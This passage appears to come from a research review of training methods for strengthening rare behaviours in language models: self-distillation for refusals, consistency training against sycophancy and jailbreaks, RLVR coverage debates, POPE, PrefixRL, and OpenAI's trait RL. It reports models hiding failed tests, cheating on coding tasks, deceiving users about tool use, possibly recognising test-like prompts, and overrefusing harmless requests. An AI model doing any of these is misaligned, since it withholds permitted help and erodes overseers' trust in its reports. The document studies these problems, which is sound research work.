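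Part of the gap arises because the two groups measured safety differently. Fu and colleagues' safety score includes the harmless WildBenign prompts, of which the ThinkSafe model refused 24% and the OPSA model 8%. Lee and colleagues did not use this benchmark. On the four benchmarks that both groups used, OPSA's advantage on this model shrinks to 2.7 points.

The studies also differed in how much training could change the model. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices, while Fu and colleagues updated every parameter. On the four shared benchmarks, the untrained model scored about 48% in one study and 50% in the other. ThinkSafe lowered this to 29.7% with LoRA and 15.5% with full fine-tuning. This 14-point difference is about five times OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe. Other settings, such as batch size, also differed, so LoRA may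 not account for all of it. Still, how much the training could change the model seems to have mattered more here than whether the rollouts were fresh.

Differences between the teachers may explain some of the rest. Lee and colleagues used a milder refusal instruction than Fu and colleagues, and gave their teacher no instruction for harmless prompts. It is unclear whether Fu and colleagues sampled ThinkSafe's refusals with their strict instruction or the original mild one. If they used the mild one, some of OPSA's advantage comes from the wording of the instruction.

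The direction of the KL divergence probably matters little here. Lee and colleagues used KL from student to teacher, while Fu and colleagues used an equal mixture of both directions. On Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues measured safety scores of 88.5 for student to teacher alone, 88.8 for teacher to student alone, and 88.2 for the mixture. The earlier calculation for a refusal opening suggests why these scores are so close. If the teacher gives the opening a probability of 0.80 and the student gives it 0.37, the two directions push almost equally hard, at 0.45 and 0.43. The two pushes differ widely for very rare openings, so this result should not carry over to rare refusals.

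Both studies found that fresh rollouts improved safety and reasoning at least slightly compared with plain ThinkSafe on this model. Fu and colleagues did not compare against the version of ThinkSafe with a KL term, which Lee and colleagues found to be safer than on-policy self-distillation.

### On-Policy Consistency Training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to one version of a prompt as it would to another. On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT), which researchers tested in 2026, does this through on-policy self-distillation, in which the student and teacher see different versions of the prompt.

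| Failure | What the student sees | What the teacher sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | A question with a wrong answer that the user favours | The question alone |
| Jailbreaks | A harmful request disguised as fiction or role-play | The plain request |
| Missing safety warnings | An ordinary question | The question and a relevant safety fact |

For sycophancy and jailbreaks, the teacher does better because its prompt contains less than the student's. The comparison method was SFT on answers that the original model had generated in advance from the teacher's prompt.

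For sycophancy, the researchers trained three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Before training, 11% to 19% of the models' answers were sycophantic, with an average of 15.4%. The average fell to 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT had the lowest rate on every model, and accuracy on questions without a suggested answer hardly changed. In one example, the user cited an expert for the claim that saturated fat raises the risk of lung cancer. After SFT, Qwen3-8B worked out that high-dose β-carotene was the correct choice but still gave the expert's answer, whereas after OPCT it gave the correct one.

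On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the original models resisted 62% to 68% of attempts, and training with either OPCT or SFT raised this to at least 96%. The researchers then used RL to train an attacker against each model and tested it on 83 requests it had not trained on. Their summary says that OPCT models resisted about 99% of these attacks and SFT models 87%. The results for the individual models average 99.6% and 90.4%, so OPCT did better on average, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The two methods tied on gpt-oss-20b.

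The same attacker broke 94% to 100% of requests on the untrained models, but this doesn't mean that refusals were rare, because the attacker had 40 attempts at each request and a single success counted as a break. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 92% of them would still fail on 96% of requests.

In some runs, SFT damaged other abilities much more than OPCT did. In the worst case, SFT on jailbreak data cut gpt-oss-20b's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, from 90.6% to 6.8%, compared with 88.4% after OPCT. This drop is far larger than the 28-point loss on MATH-500 that the researchers mention. The model's scores for science questions and instruction following also collapsed, which suggests broken output more than lost mathematical skill. In the sycophancy experiments, SFT at first made the same model collapse because some training answers lacked a separate reasoning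 part, and the researchers fixed this by removing those answers.

The jailbreak comparison also used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for OPCT. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting, so the higher rate may have caused some of SFT's damage. OPCT also lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 80.8% to 59.2%, nearly as far as SFT, which lowered it to 57.4%.

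For safety warnings, the researchers trained the models on 54 facts about subjects such as medicines and chemicals, and tested them on 50 about animals, children and the outdoors. OPCT did better than SFT on two of three models and about equally well on the third. The grader accepted a warning, a safer alternative or a refusal, so the score doesn't show how often the models gave warnings. In one example, a user asked for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's instructions were to answer helpfully, mention the choking risk and not refuse, but the student trained with OPCT declined to give a recipe. On harmless questions about similar subjects, Llama-3.1-8B also refused more often after OPCT, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

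### A teacher steered towards refusal

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates the teacher without a prompt. It compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal, then adds that direction to the teacher's activations at every token. Harmful requests succeeded against this teacher almost 0% of the time, compared with 0.7% to 4.5% for a teacher given a system prompt.

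The steered teacher also refuses harmless requests, so copying all its preferences would be harmful. SafeSteer therefore trains only on harmful prompts and limits the loss to the 50 tokens that steering most consistently favours, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". With 100 training prompts, the rate of harmful answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 4.6% to 1.5%. On the four models tested, average scores for general abilities changed by less than one point. Applying the loss to all tokens lowered coding and mathematics scores on every model, by up to 5.3 points.

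The choice of tokens matters. When Li and colleagues chose them from text the unsteered model generated, the list for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was mostly paragraph breaks. Training then taught the model to insert breaks instead of refusing, and the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

The four models already resisted 95% to 97% of harmful requests, so SafeSteer has not shown that it can strengthen a rare behaviour. Steering might still help when no instruction makes the behaviour common, if the model's activations contain a usable direction for it. But a coding agent steered towards admitting failures might also report failures when every test has passed, just as the steered teacher refuses harmless requests.

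### Reframing the question

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, where a model refuses or gives a generic warning although a safe and useful answer exists. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to bring out a legitimate need behind it, following guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone. It then revises its original answer to meet that need. A judge model keeps the revisions it judges more helpful than the original answers, and SFT trains the model to give them in response to the original prompts.

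Manoranjan and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of sensitive prompts. On one set, before any fine-tuning, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-27B's revised answers in 70% of comparisons and its original answers in 4%. When the same model was told to assume good intentions, without rewriting the prompt, the judge preferred the new answers in 45% of comparisons and the originals in 34%. The judge found almost no difference in harmfulness between original and revised answers. Fine-tuning on the revised answers also made most model families more helpful without making them less safe, and was competitive with fine-tuning on a larger teacher's answers. The same judge filtered the training data and scored the results, but two other judge models agreed with it.

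These comparisons are relative, so they don't give a starting rate for helpful answers. The original answer was at least as helpful as the revised one on 30% of prompts for Qwen3.5-27B and 77% for Mistral-7B. The judge preferred Mistral-7B's original answers in 55% of comparisons and its revisions in 23%. Without the filter, SFT would have trained Mistral-7B mostly on answers worse than its own.

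## Experiments on problems where correct answers are rare

The experiments on refusal and sycophancy mostly began with behaviours that the models already showed fairly often. Researchers can study much lower starting rates in mathematics and programming, because a program can check an answer against the known one, run tests on code or verify a formal proof. They can therefore score very large numbers of rollouts with few mistakes, and use pass@k to measure how often a model solves each problem before and after training. Reinforcement learning with such automatic checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

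### Whether training adds solutions or only makes them more frequent

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and narrows the range of problems it can solve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning. The models they tested, mainly Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, are now old, but researchers still argue about the result.

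More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for school word problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The untrained and trained models had each solved 25 such problems. The untrained model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them and the trained model for 23, so guessing doesn't explain the result.

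One-attempt accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises its success rate to 100% on five of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other five, pass@1 and pass@256 both become 50%.

Later experiments have found the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The drop is weak evidence alone, since on a test of 30 problems it would mean solving 19 instead of 20. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the model solves only occasionally before RL, where training makes it converge on one kind of answer.

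The clearest opposing result comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The trained model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256, where it solved 96.3% and the starting model 85.7%. Of the roughly 300 problems, the trained model solved 33 that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model needed more than 256 attempts to match the trained model's result with eight. *AuXSpec* cites earlier evidence that long RL runs add the most where the starting model is weak. This may explain part of the disagreement, since the models in the other studies had probably seen far more mathematics than formal specifications.

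In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary RLVR with their own method on the same five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Some of the new ability therefore came from the stronger model's solutions.

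### What pass@k can settle

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, pass@256 rises from 23% to nearly 100%. The problem will usually count as newly solved, although the model could already produce the solution before training. In *AuXSpec*, the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, which suggests that the model could already solve some of the problems counted as newly solved.

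No number of failed attempts can prove that a model was unable to produce a solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually include a correct answer if the number of attempts, k, were astronomically large. The conclusion is firmer when the untrained model outperforms the trained one at large k, because training must then have made some solutions rarer.

A rise from 0.1% to 5% is a success for someone strengthening a rare behaviour, whatever the rise is called. A user of the coding agent reads one report, not the best of 256, so pass@1 is the admission rate that matters in use. Large-k results matter during training, because a behaviour that stops appearing in batches is no longer reinforced.

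### How GRPO neglects unlikely correct answers

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used formal theorem proving to look for the cause of the lost coverage. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a lucky guess can't pass. After GRPO training, the model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts but worse with several hundred.

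The researchers first worked out which solutions would have to become more likely to improve pass@N. Suppose clipping lets an update raise the probability of each correct proof by 20%, so that a success rate of p becomes 1.2p. For a theorem with p = 1/2, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at almost 100%. For one with p = 1/512, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Improving pass@N therefore depends mostly on raising the probability of solutions that have a probability of around 1/N.

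Andre He and colleagues sorted the 32 attempts at each theorem by their probability under the starting model. They found that GRPO training usually made the likeliest correct proofs more likely, but almost never did so for the least likely ones. They call this rank bias. Nothing in the GRPO formula favours likely proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes.

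Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, takes a little away from correct proofs that are already likely:

reward = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G).

R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, G is the group size, and the most probable attempt has rank 0. In a group of 32, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt and 0.99 if it is the least probable. Taking more gradient steps on each batch also helped, because once the likely proofs reach the clipping limit, the later steps act only on the others. The table shows how many training theorems each version solved in 32 attempts. All the modified versions also had a stronger KL penalty, which on its own stopped the decline at large N but added little.

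| Training | Theorems solved, out of 9,600 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward, one step | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two steps | 8,065 |

On 200 theorems held back from training, the unlikeliness reward clearly improved results with many attempts but made them slightly worse with one or two. In a larger run, pass@128 on these theorems was 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the starting model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own RL-trained version. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, the DeepSeek version scored slightly higher, 51.2% to 50.6%. Nearly all the proofs were under 512 tokens, and He and colleagues caution that GRPO may behave differently with long reasoning.

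The unlikeliness reward has no effect on a success that is the only one in its group. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a single success among failures gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.75 or 1. At a 2% admission rate, most groups of 16 rollouts that contain an admission contain only one, so the unlikeliness reward would seldom affect the coding agent until admissions became more common.

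*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cancellation by adding a bonus after GRPO's normalisation. The bonus goes to correct answers that differ in meaning from the model's other answers to the same problem. On Qwen3-1.7B, the bonus alone raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over GRPO by 4.0 points with one attempt and 4.2 points with 16.

### Correct strategies that push each other down

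Rare solutions can also lose probability because the model succeeds in another way. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, an October 2026 study, start from the effect of one training example on the rest of a model's outputs. If the model trains on output j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, the log-probability of output i changes by approximately

η × Aⱼ × (∇ log π(i) · ∇ log π(j)).

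The dot product is positive when similar parameter changes would make both outputs more likely. Huang and colleagues measured it for correct answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mathematics problems. Answers that used the same method mostly strengthened each other, while the effect between answers that used different methods was weak or negative. Rewarding a common correct method can therefore make a rare one rarer, even though the grader would mark both correct.

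Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate, answer length and clipping, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per problem. They argue that a model with so few strategies can't stay accurate across varied problems. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes. The exception was GPQA, whose questions have only four possible answers, so one strategy may be enough.

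A KL penalty gives limited protection. If two methods always succeed, the reweighted target keeps their original proportions. But suppose one succeeds every time and the other 90% of the time. With β = 0.02, which He and colleagues used for GRPO, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the first method by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148. A small difference in reliability is enough to nearly eliminate a method that usually works.

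The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four different methods for each training problem and adds a penalty when some grow faster than others. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best other training method. With 128 attempts, the advantage was 32.6 points. Suggesting the methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement, which supports the idea that preserving strategies matters. At test time the model receives no suggestions, but it still proposes and checks a method first, so the test prompt is not quite ordinary.

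For a coding agent, losing variety in the wording of admissions would do little harm. It would be more serious if training made admissions more likely after a failed unit test but less likely after, say, a timeout.

### POPE: the beginning of a solution in the prompt

None of these corrections can strengthen a solution that the model never samples. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *POPE* with 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They gave the model the beginning of a human-written solution and told it to continue from there. They used the shortest beginning that led to at least one success or, if none did, a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half the training prompts included this guidance, and the other half were the original problems alone. The model never trained on the human text itself.

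The update for a guided rollout keeps the guidance in the prompt, unlike the methods that delete a hint before training, so any gain on the original problem has to come from generalisation or from later successes without guidance. The table gives results on the hard training problems without guidance.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
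| SFT on human beginnings with the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| RL on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The gain carries over to the original prompt. The first row also shows that the model could occasionally solve these problems, despite the 128 failures. At a success rate of 0.6%, only about one in 20 groups of eight rollouts contains a success, yet ordinary RL on the hard problems still raised pass@1 to 13.6%. Guidance added another two points. Its advantage was much larger when the mixture included 1,000 easy problems, because they had almost cancelled the progress of ordinary RL.

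Easy problems can slow a model's learning on hard ones, an effect Qu and colleagues call ray interference. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, and the easy ones produce successes from the start, so they determine most of the early updates. In a test with two problems, adding an unrelated easy problem made the model learn the hard one much more slowly. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, describes a typical run in which the share of problems the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts first fell and then rose. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems that it could solve before training.

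Several obvious remedies failed. Rewarding varied token choices made the model's outputs increasingly random but did not help it solve more problems. Training directly for pass@k gave worse results as k increased, because that objective still requires at least one success and reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers.

The wording of the guidance affected how well the gain transferred. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the partial solution, it did better on guided problems and worse on the original ones. They explain that a model that restates the guidance in its reasoning passes through steps it could also reach unaided, so it can use what it learns there without the guidance. The result fits the experiments on inoculation prompting, in which a model learned a behaviour mainly for the prompt it trained on. A developer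 who uses an instruction to make the coding agent admit failures should therefore measure the admission rate without the instruction throughout training.

POPE also did better on new problems. Its pass@1 on AIME 2025 was 53.1%, compared with 49.6% after ordinary RL on the hard problems. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, it was 37.8%, compared with 31.0%.

### PrefixRL: the beginning of the model's own success

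PrefixRL does without human solutions. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, chose 1,000 problems that a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to reason at length, had failed in 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model had solved each of them once. The procedure is then:

1. Cut each successful output at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length.
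2. Add each beginning, or prefix, to the original problem to make an easier one.
3. Run RL on the 3,000 easier problems and the 1,000 originals, without training on the tokens in the prefixes.

This method uses the rare success to find a promising position rather than as text to imitate. It also avoids the unstable importance weights that come with training on old outputs. When Setlur and colleagues trained on the same successes with clipped weights, the gradients were much noisier and their size spiked suddenly.

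To test transfer directly, the researchers trained only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy improved first for prefixes of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and finally for the original problems. When every training prefix was very long, accuracy on the original problems took much longer to rise but had improved somewhat after 800 steps. They call this spread to earlier positions back-generalisation, and it has no theoretical guarantee. Their proofs cover training on problems both with and without prefixes, and assume that some policy the model can represent would reproduce every successful output.

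With equal compute, including the compute used to find the first successes, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was 45 points higher than that of the best alternative, SFT on the successes followed by RL. PrefixRL also needed about half the compute to reach the same accuracy. With a Qwen3 model, its advantage was 30 points. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Pass@32 on the training problems also kept rising with PrefixRL but levelled off with the other methods, so PrefixRL did more than make occasional successes reliable.

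The model can move away from the approach in its prefixes. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, as did nearly 90% of the model's continuations at first. During training, that share of continuations fell, and another approach that began in under 2% of them became common. The same shift appeared in answers to the original problem. This is a direct observation of a rare strategy becoming more common under the original prompt, though it covers only one problem and relies on a keyword search.

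Finding a good prefix without a prior success is harder. ExTra also restarts from partial solutions, choosing those where the model was least uncertain about its next tokens. Without the bonus for varied answers, these restarts raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

For the coding agent, a prefix could end just after the agent opens the test log in one of its rare honest runs. Training would then cover the report directly. The steps inside the prefix receive no update, so the agent would learn to open the log more often only through back-generalisation.

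### R3L: another try from the point of failure

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns failed attempts into successful ones. For each task, the model makes four ordinary attempts. It then reviews each one using feedback such as error messages, identifies the step where it first went wrong, and tries again from there with its own advice in the prompt. Before training, the program deletes the advice, so the update teaches the model to take the better steps without it. The update excludes the steps before the restart, which both attempts share. R3L uses no importance weights, because Shi and colleagues consider them unreliable for attempts that the model made with advice.

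R3L also gives successful attempts more influence. An attempt with the highest reward gets an advantage of 3, other above-average attempts get three times their usual advantage, and failures keep theirs. The effect is smallest when successes are rarest, because GRPO would already give a single full success in a group of eight an advantage of 2.65, compared with only 1 for each of four full successes.

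With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, R3L scored 0.928 on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, compared with 0.720 for GRPO and 0.914 for the best alternative. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, R3L scored 0.663 and GRPO scored 0.614. Removing the retry step lowered R3L's accuracy on school word problems from 72.1% to 56.2%. Retries beat the original attempt 64.7% of the time on ALFWorld but only 16.4% of the time on harder mathematics problems, so the method has fewer improved attempts to train on where successes are rarest.

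Because the training data contain no advice, the gains apply to the ordinary task prompt. But Shi and colleagues report average scores, not results on problems that the model could not solve before, so their evidence about rare behaviours is less direct than the results for POPE and PrefixRL.

The emphasis on successes also conflicts with earlier work. *CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which penalising only wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while reinforcing only correct answers made outputs less varied. These results and R3L's could both hold. If a model has several good answers, penalising a bad one shifts some probability to them, but if nearly all its answers are bad, most of that probability goes to other bad answers. R3L's average scores would not show a loss of variety.

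### From checked answers to judged behaviour

Much of this should apply to honesty too. For example, easy prompts could dominate a mixture of honesty prompts, as they do in mathematics. Honesty may even be easier to strengthen in one respect, because a coding agent that hides a failed test can usually report it without learning a new skill, whereas the models in these experiments often lacked a workable approach to the problem.

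The main difference is that a proof checker almost never accepts a bad proof, while a judge that reads reports will sometimes accept a misleading one. If the judge accepts 1% of misleading reports, as in the earlier example, and the agent never admits a failure, the chance that at least one of 512 reports passes is still 99.4%. Pass@k at large k would then measure the judge's mistakes, and a search for rare successes would collect the misleading reports it accepted. Unlikeliness rewards and restarts from successful beginnings would then reinforce those reports.

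R3L has a further problem when a judge scores the outputs. Its model learns from feedback on what went wrong, and a report revised after criticism may become more honest or merely more convincing. Shi and colleagues tested R3L only on tasks with checkable results and left open whether automated retries would be reliable under subjective criteria.

A program can check some kinds of honesty, such as whether the coding agent's report matches the test log, so an experiment like POPE or PrefixRL would be possible for admissions, with few grading errors. No such log shows whether a model has expressed the right amount of doubt or left out an inconvenient fact. Even in mathematics, the check usually covers only the final answer. On the hardest competition problems that Yue and colleagues examined by hand, the trained model answered six correctly but gave a valid argument for only four of them.

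## Training runs that reward honesty and other beneficial traits

A program can't check some kinds of honesty, such as whether a medical answer expresses the right amount of doubt, so developers usually reward them by having a language model grade answers against written criteria. OpenAI trained a model on such criteria in 2026 and measured whether the improvement spread to behaviour the training never rewarded. If it does, developers could train honesty on prompts where the model is fairly often honest and hope that it also becomes more honest where it almost never is.

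### Fifteen traits and their criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. They had a language model write conversations, each based on a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. They steered the model towards hard cases with conflicting interests or missing facts, where a blanket refusal would be a poor answer. Each conversation had its own grading criteria.

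In one example, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the model cited earlier. To meet the criteria, the model must retract the claim clearly, invent no citations, separate the evidence on Crohn's disease from that on ulcerative colitis, and offer only claims the user can check.

Criteria like these can reduce the shortage of successes that limits training on rare behaviours. Suppose an answer meets each of four criteria 30% of the time, independently of the others. It then meets all four 0.8% of the time, so about 88% of groups of 16 answers contain no complete success. With a pass/fail grader, those groups would give GRPO no training signal. If each criterion earns a quarter of a point instead, the chance that all 16 answers get the same score is less than one in a million, and training can favour answers that meet two criteria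 over those that meet one. The coding agent could likewise earn part of its score for opening the test log, although it might learn to earn the easy points and still leave out the failure.

### Scores against a matched baseline

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations. They compared the result with a baseline trained from the same model with the same amount of compute, but only on the standard mixture. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on new conversations for the seven traits they tested.

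| Trait | What a good answer does | Baseline | With trait training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Claims no more than the evidence supports | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Corrigibility | Accepts correction and preserves human oversight | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spots hazards early and prefers reversible steps | 0.37 | 0.58 |
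| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protects the weaker party | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Prefers open criteria to prestige or dominance | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Universalizable fairness | Applies the same standards if the parties swap places | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The baseline scores were measured at the end of standard RL, so they show what the same compute achieves without the trait data, not where the model started. They are averages, not probabilities of a behaviour, so a score of 0.26 for corrigibility could mean that a quarter of the answers were perfect or that every answer met about a quarter of the criteria. Either way, these traits were well above the 2% in the running example.

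The more important comparison used 53 other tests, with different formats and graders, covering subjects such as deception, cheating on code, and mental health. The model with trait training beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

One of these tests comes closer to measuring a rare good behaviour. It checks whether a model deceives people about its use of tools, which the trait conversations did not cover. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the baseline misbehaved 91.3% of the time and the trained model 67.8%, so good behaviour rose from about 9% to 32%. This is a fivefold increase in the odds, and the same increase would raise a 2% admission rate to about 9%. But refusals also rose by 16 points, which may account for much of the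 gain. On prompts that neither model refused, the average score rose only from 0.05 to 0.12.

### Transfer from health conversations to code

Some of the 53 tests cover the same subjects as the training conversations, so Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained two models on narrower data. They trained the first without trait conversations about health or science, and it still improved on health and mental-health tests. They trained the second with only health conversations in its 5%, and tested it on other subjects.

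The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, which could easily be due to chance.

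Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this transfer surprised them at first. Researchers had already found the reverse, called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice also misbehaves on other subjects. One proposed explanation is that training strengthens a general persona that affects answers on many subjects. The covariance identity describes only how reweighting changes other behaviours on the training prompts. Transfer from medical answers to code requires something more, such as parameters that affect honesty in both.

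If such a shared tendency exists, models that do well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 tests, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, slightly above the range of −0.02 to 0.03 that shuffled scores produced. A single factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% for shuffled scores. The tests therefore have something in common, but most of what each one measures is specific to that test. A developer who trains a model to be honest about medicine still has to test separately whether the model reports honestly on its coding work.

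### More refusals and smaller gains on real prompts

A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing more often. The model with trait training refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On a test of how a model responds to users who rely on it emotionally, refusals rose from 7% to 40%.

To separate refusals from better answers, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two models only on prompts both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of the 20 tests measure the traits that the training rewarded, and without those the average gain is 0.061. The gain is close to zero for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, but 0.218 for cheating on impossible coding tasks. The coding result is uncertain,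 because in a separate analysis of such tasks both models misbehaved in just under half of cases.

A model might also behave better only when a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests use prompts based on real use of OpenAI's products, and the trained model beat the baseline on 14 of them. The average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The real prompts may leave less room for improvement, or the model may have partly learned to recognise test-like situations. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to behaviour in use.

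### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues next tried to undo the good behaviour. They began each conversation with instructions for the model to take on a harmful or a helpful role, then averaged its scores over five health and mental-health tests.

| Added instruction | Baseline | With trait training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
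| Give disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The instruction to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trained model's by 26%. An instruction to give careful guidance raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so trait training did not simply teach the model to ignore its instructions. These instructions were fixed, though, and an adaptive attack such as PAIR might lower the scores further.

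The evidence on harmful fine-tuning is weaker. After training on bad medical advice, the model that had received trait training lost 0.08 on the general misalignment test and 0.07 on a set of alignment questions. The comparison model, which had received no RL, lost 0.36 and 0.46. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that standard RL might have given the same protection.

Trait training made only a small difference on the medical tests. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, fell by 0.31 with trait training and 0.35 without it. Trait training apparently did more to stop bad medical advice from affecting other behaviour than to stop the model from learning to give it.

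### Which ingredient made the difference

The most informative control used the same conversations with a different reward. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when the grader rewarded the traits, but none did when it rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. The gains therefore depend on the grading criteria, not only on the conversations. The health-only run shows that broad transfer doesn't require training on all twelve domains.

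The effects of other parts of the training are harder to separate. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train on each of the fifteen traits separately, so the gains could depend on only a few of them. They also did not run SFT on good answers to the same conversations, which would have tested whether the model needed to learn from its own fresh rollouts. Kutasov and colleagues achieved broad transfer from SFT on advice conversations with explanations, so broad transfer may not require RL.

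The model with trait training also improved on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, from 23.4% to 30.5%. It isn't obvious why conversations about honesty and fairness would help a model fix code, and some of the gap may come from other differences between the two runs. The reported error bars don't account for this, because they cover variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs. The alignment gains are more convincing because all three versions of the trait data produced them and the helpfulness control did not.

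A developer such as OpenAI can test these methods in a realistic training mixture and on prompts from actual users, which outside researchers can seldom do. But if the developer doesn't publish its training data and environments, outsiders can't change the grader or remove a group of scenarios. They have to build their own versions, and if the method then fails, the cause may be a difference in the materials rather than a flaw in the method.

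### An open replication on three models

In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built such a version from synthetic scenarios and open RL environments, and published their code, data and trained models. In their main experiment, they trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with LoRA for 100 steps of GRPO. At each step, they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts.

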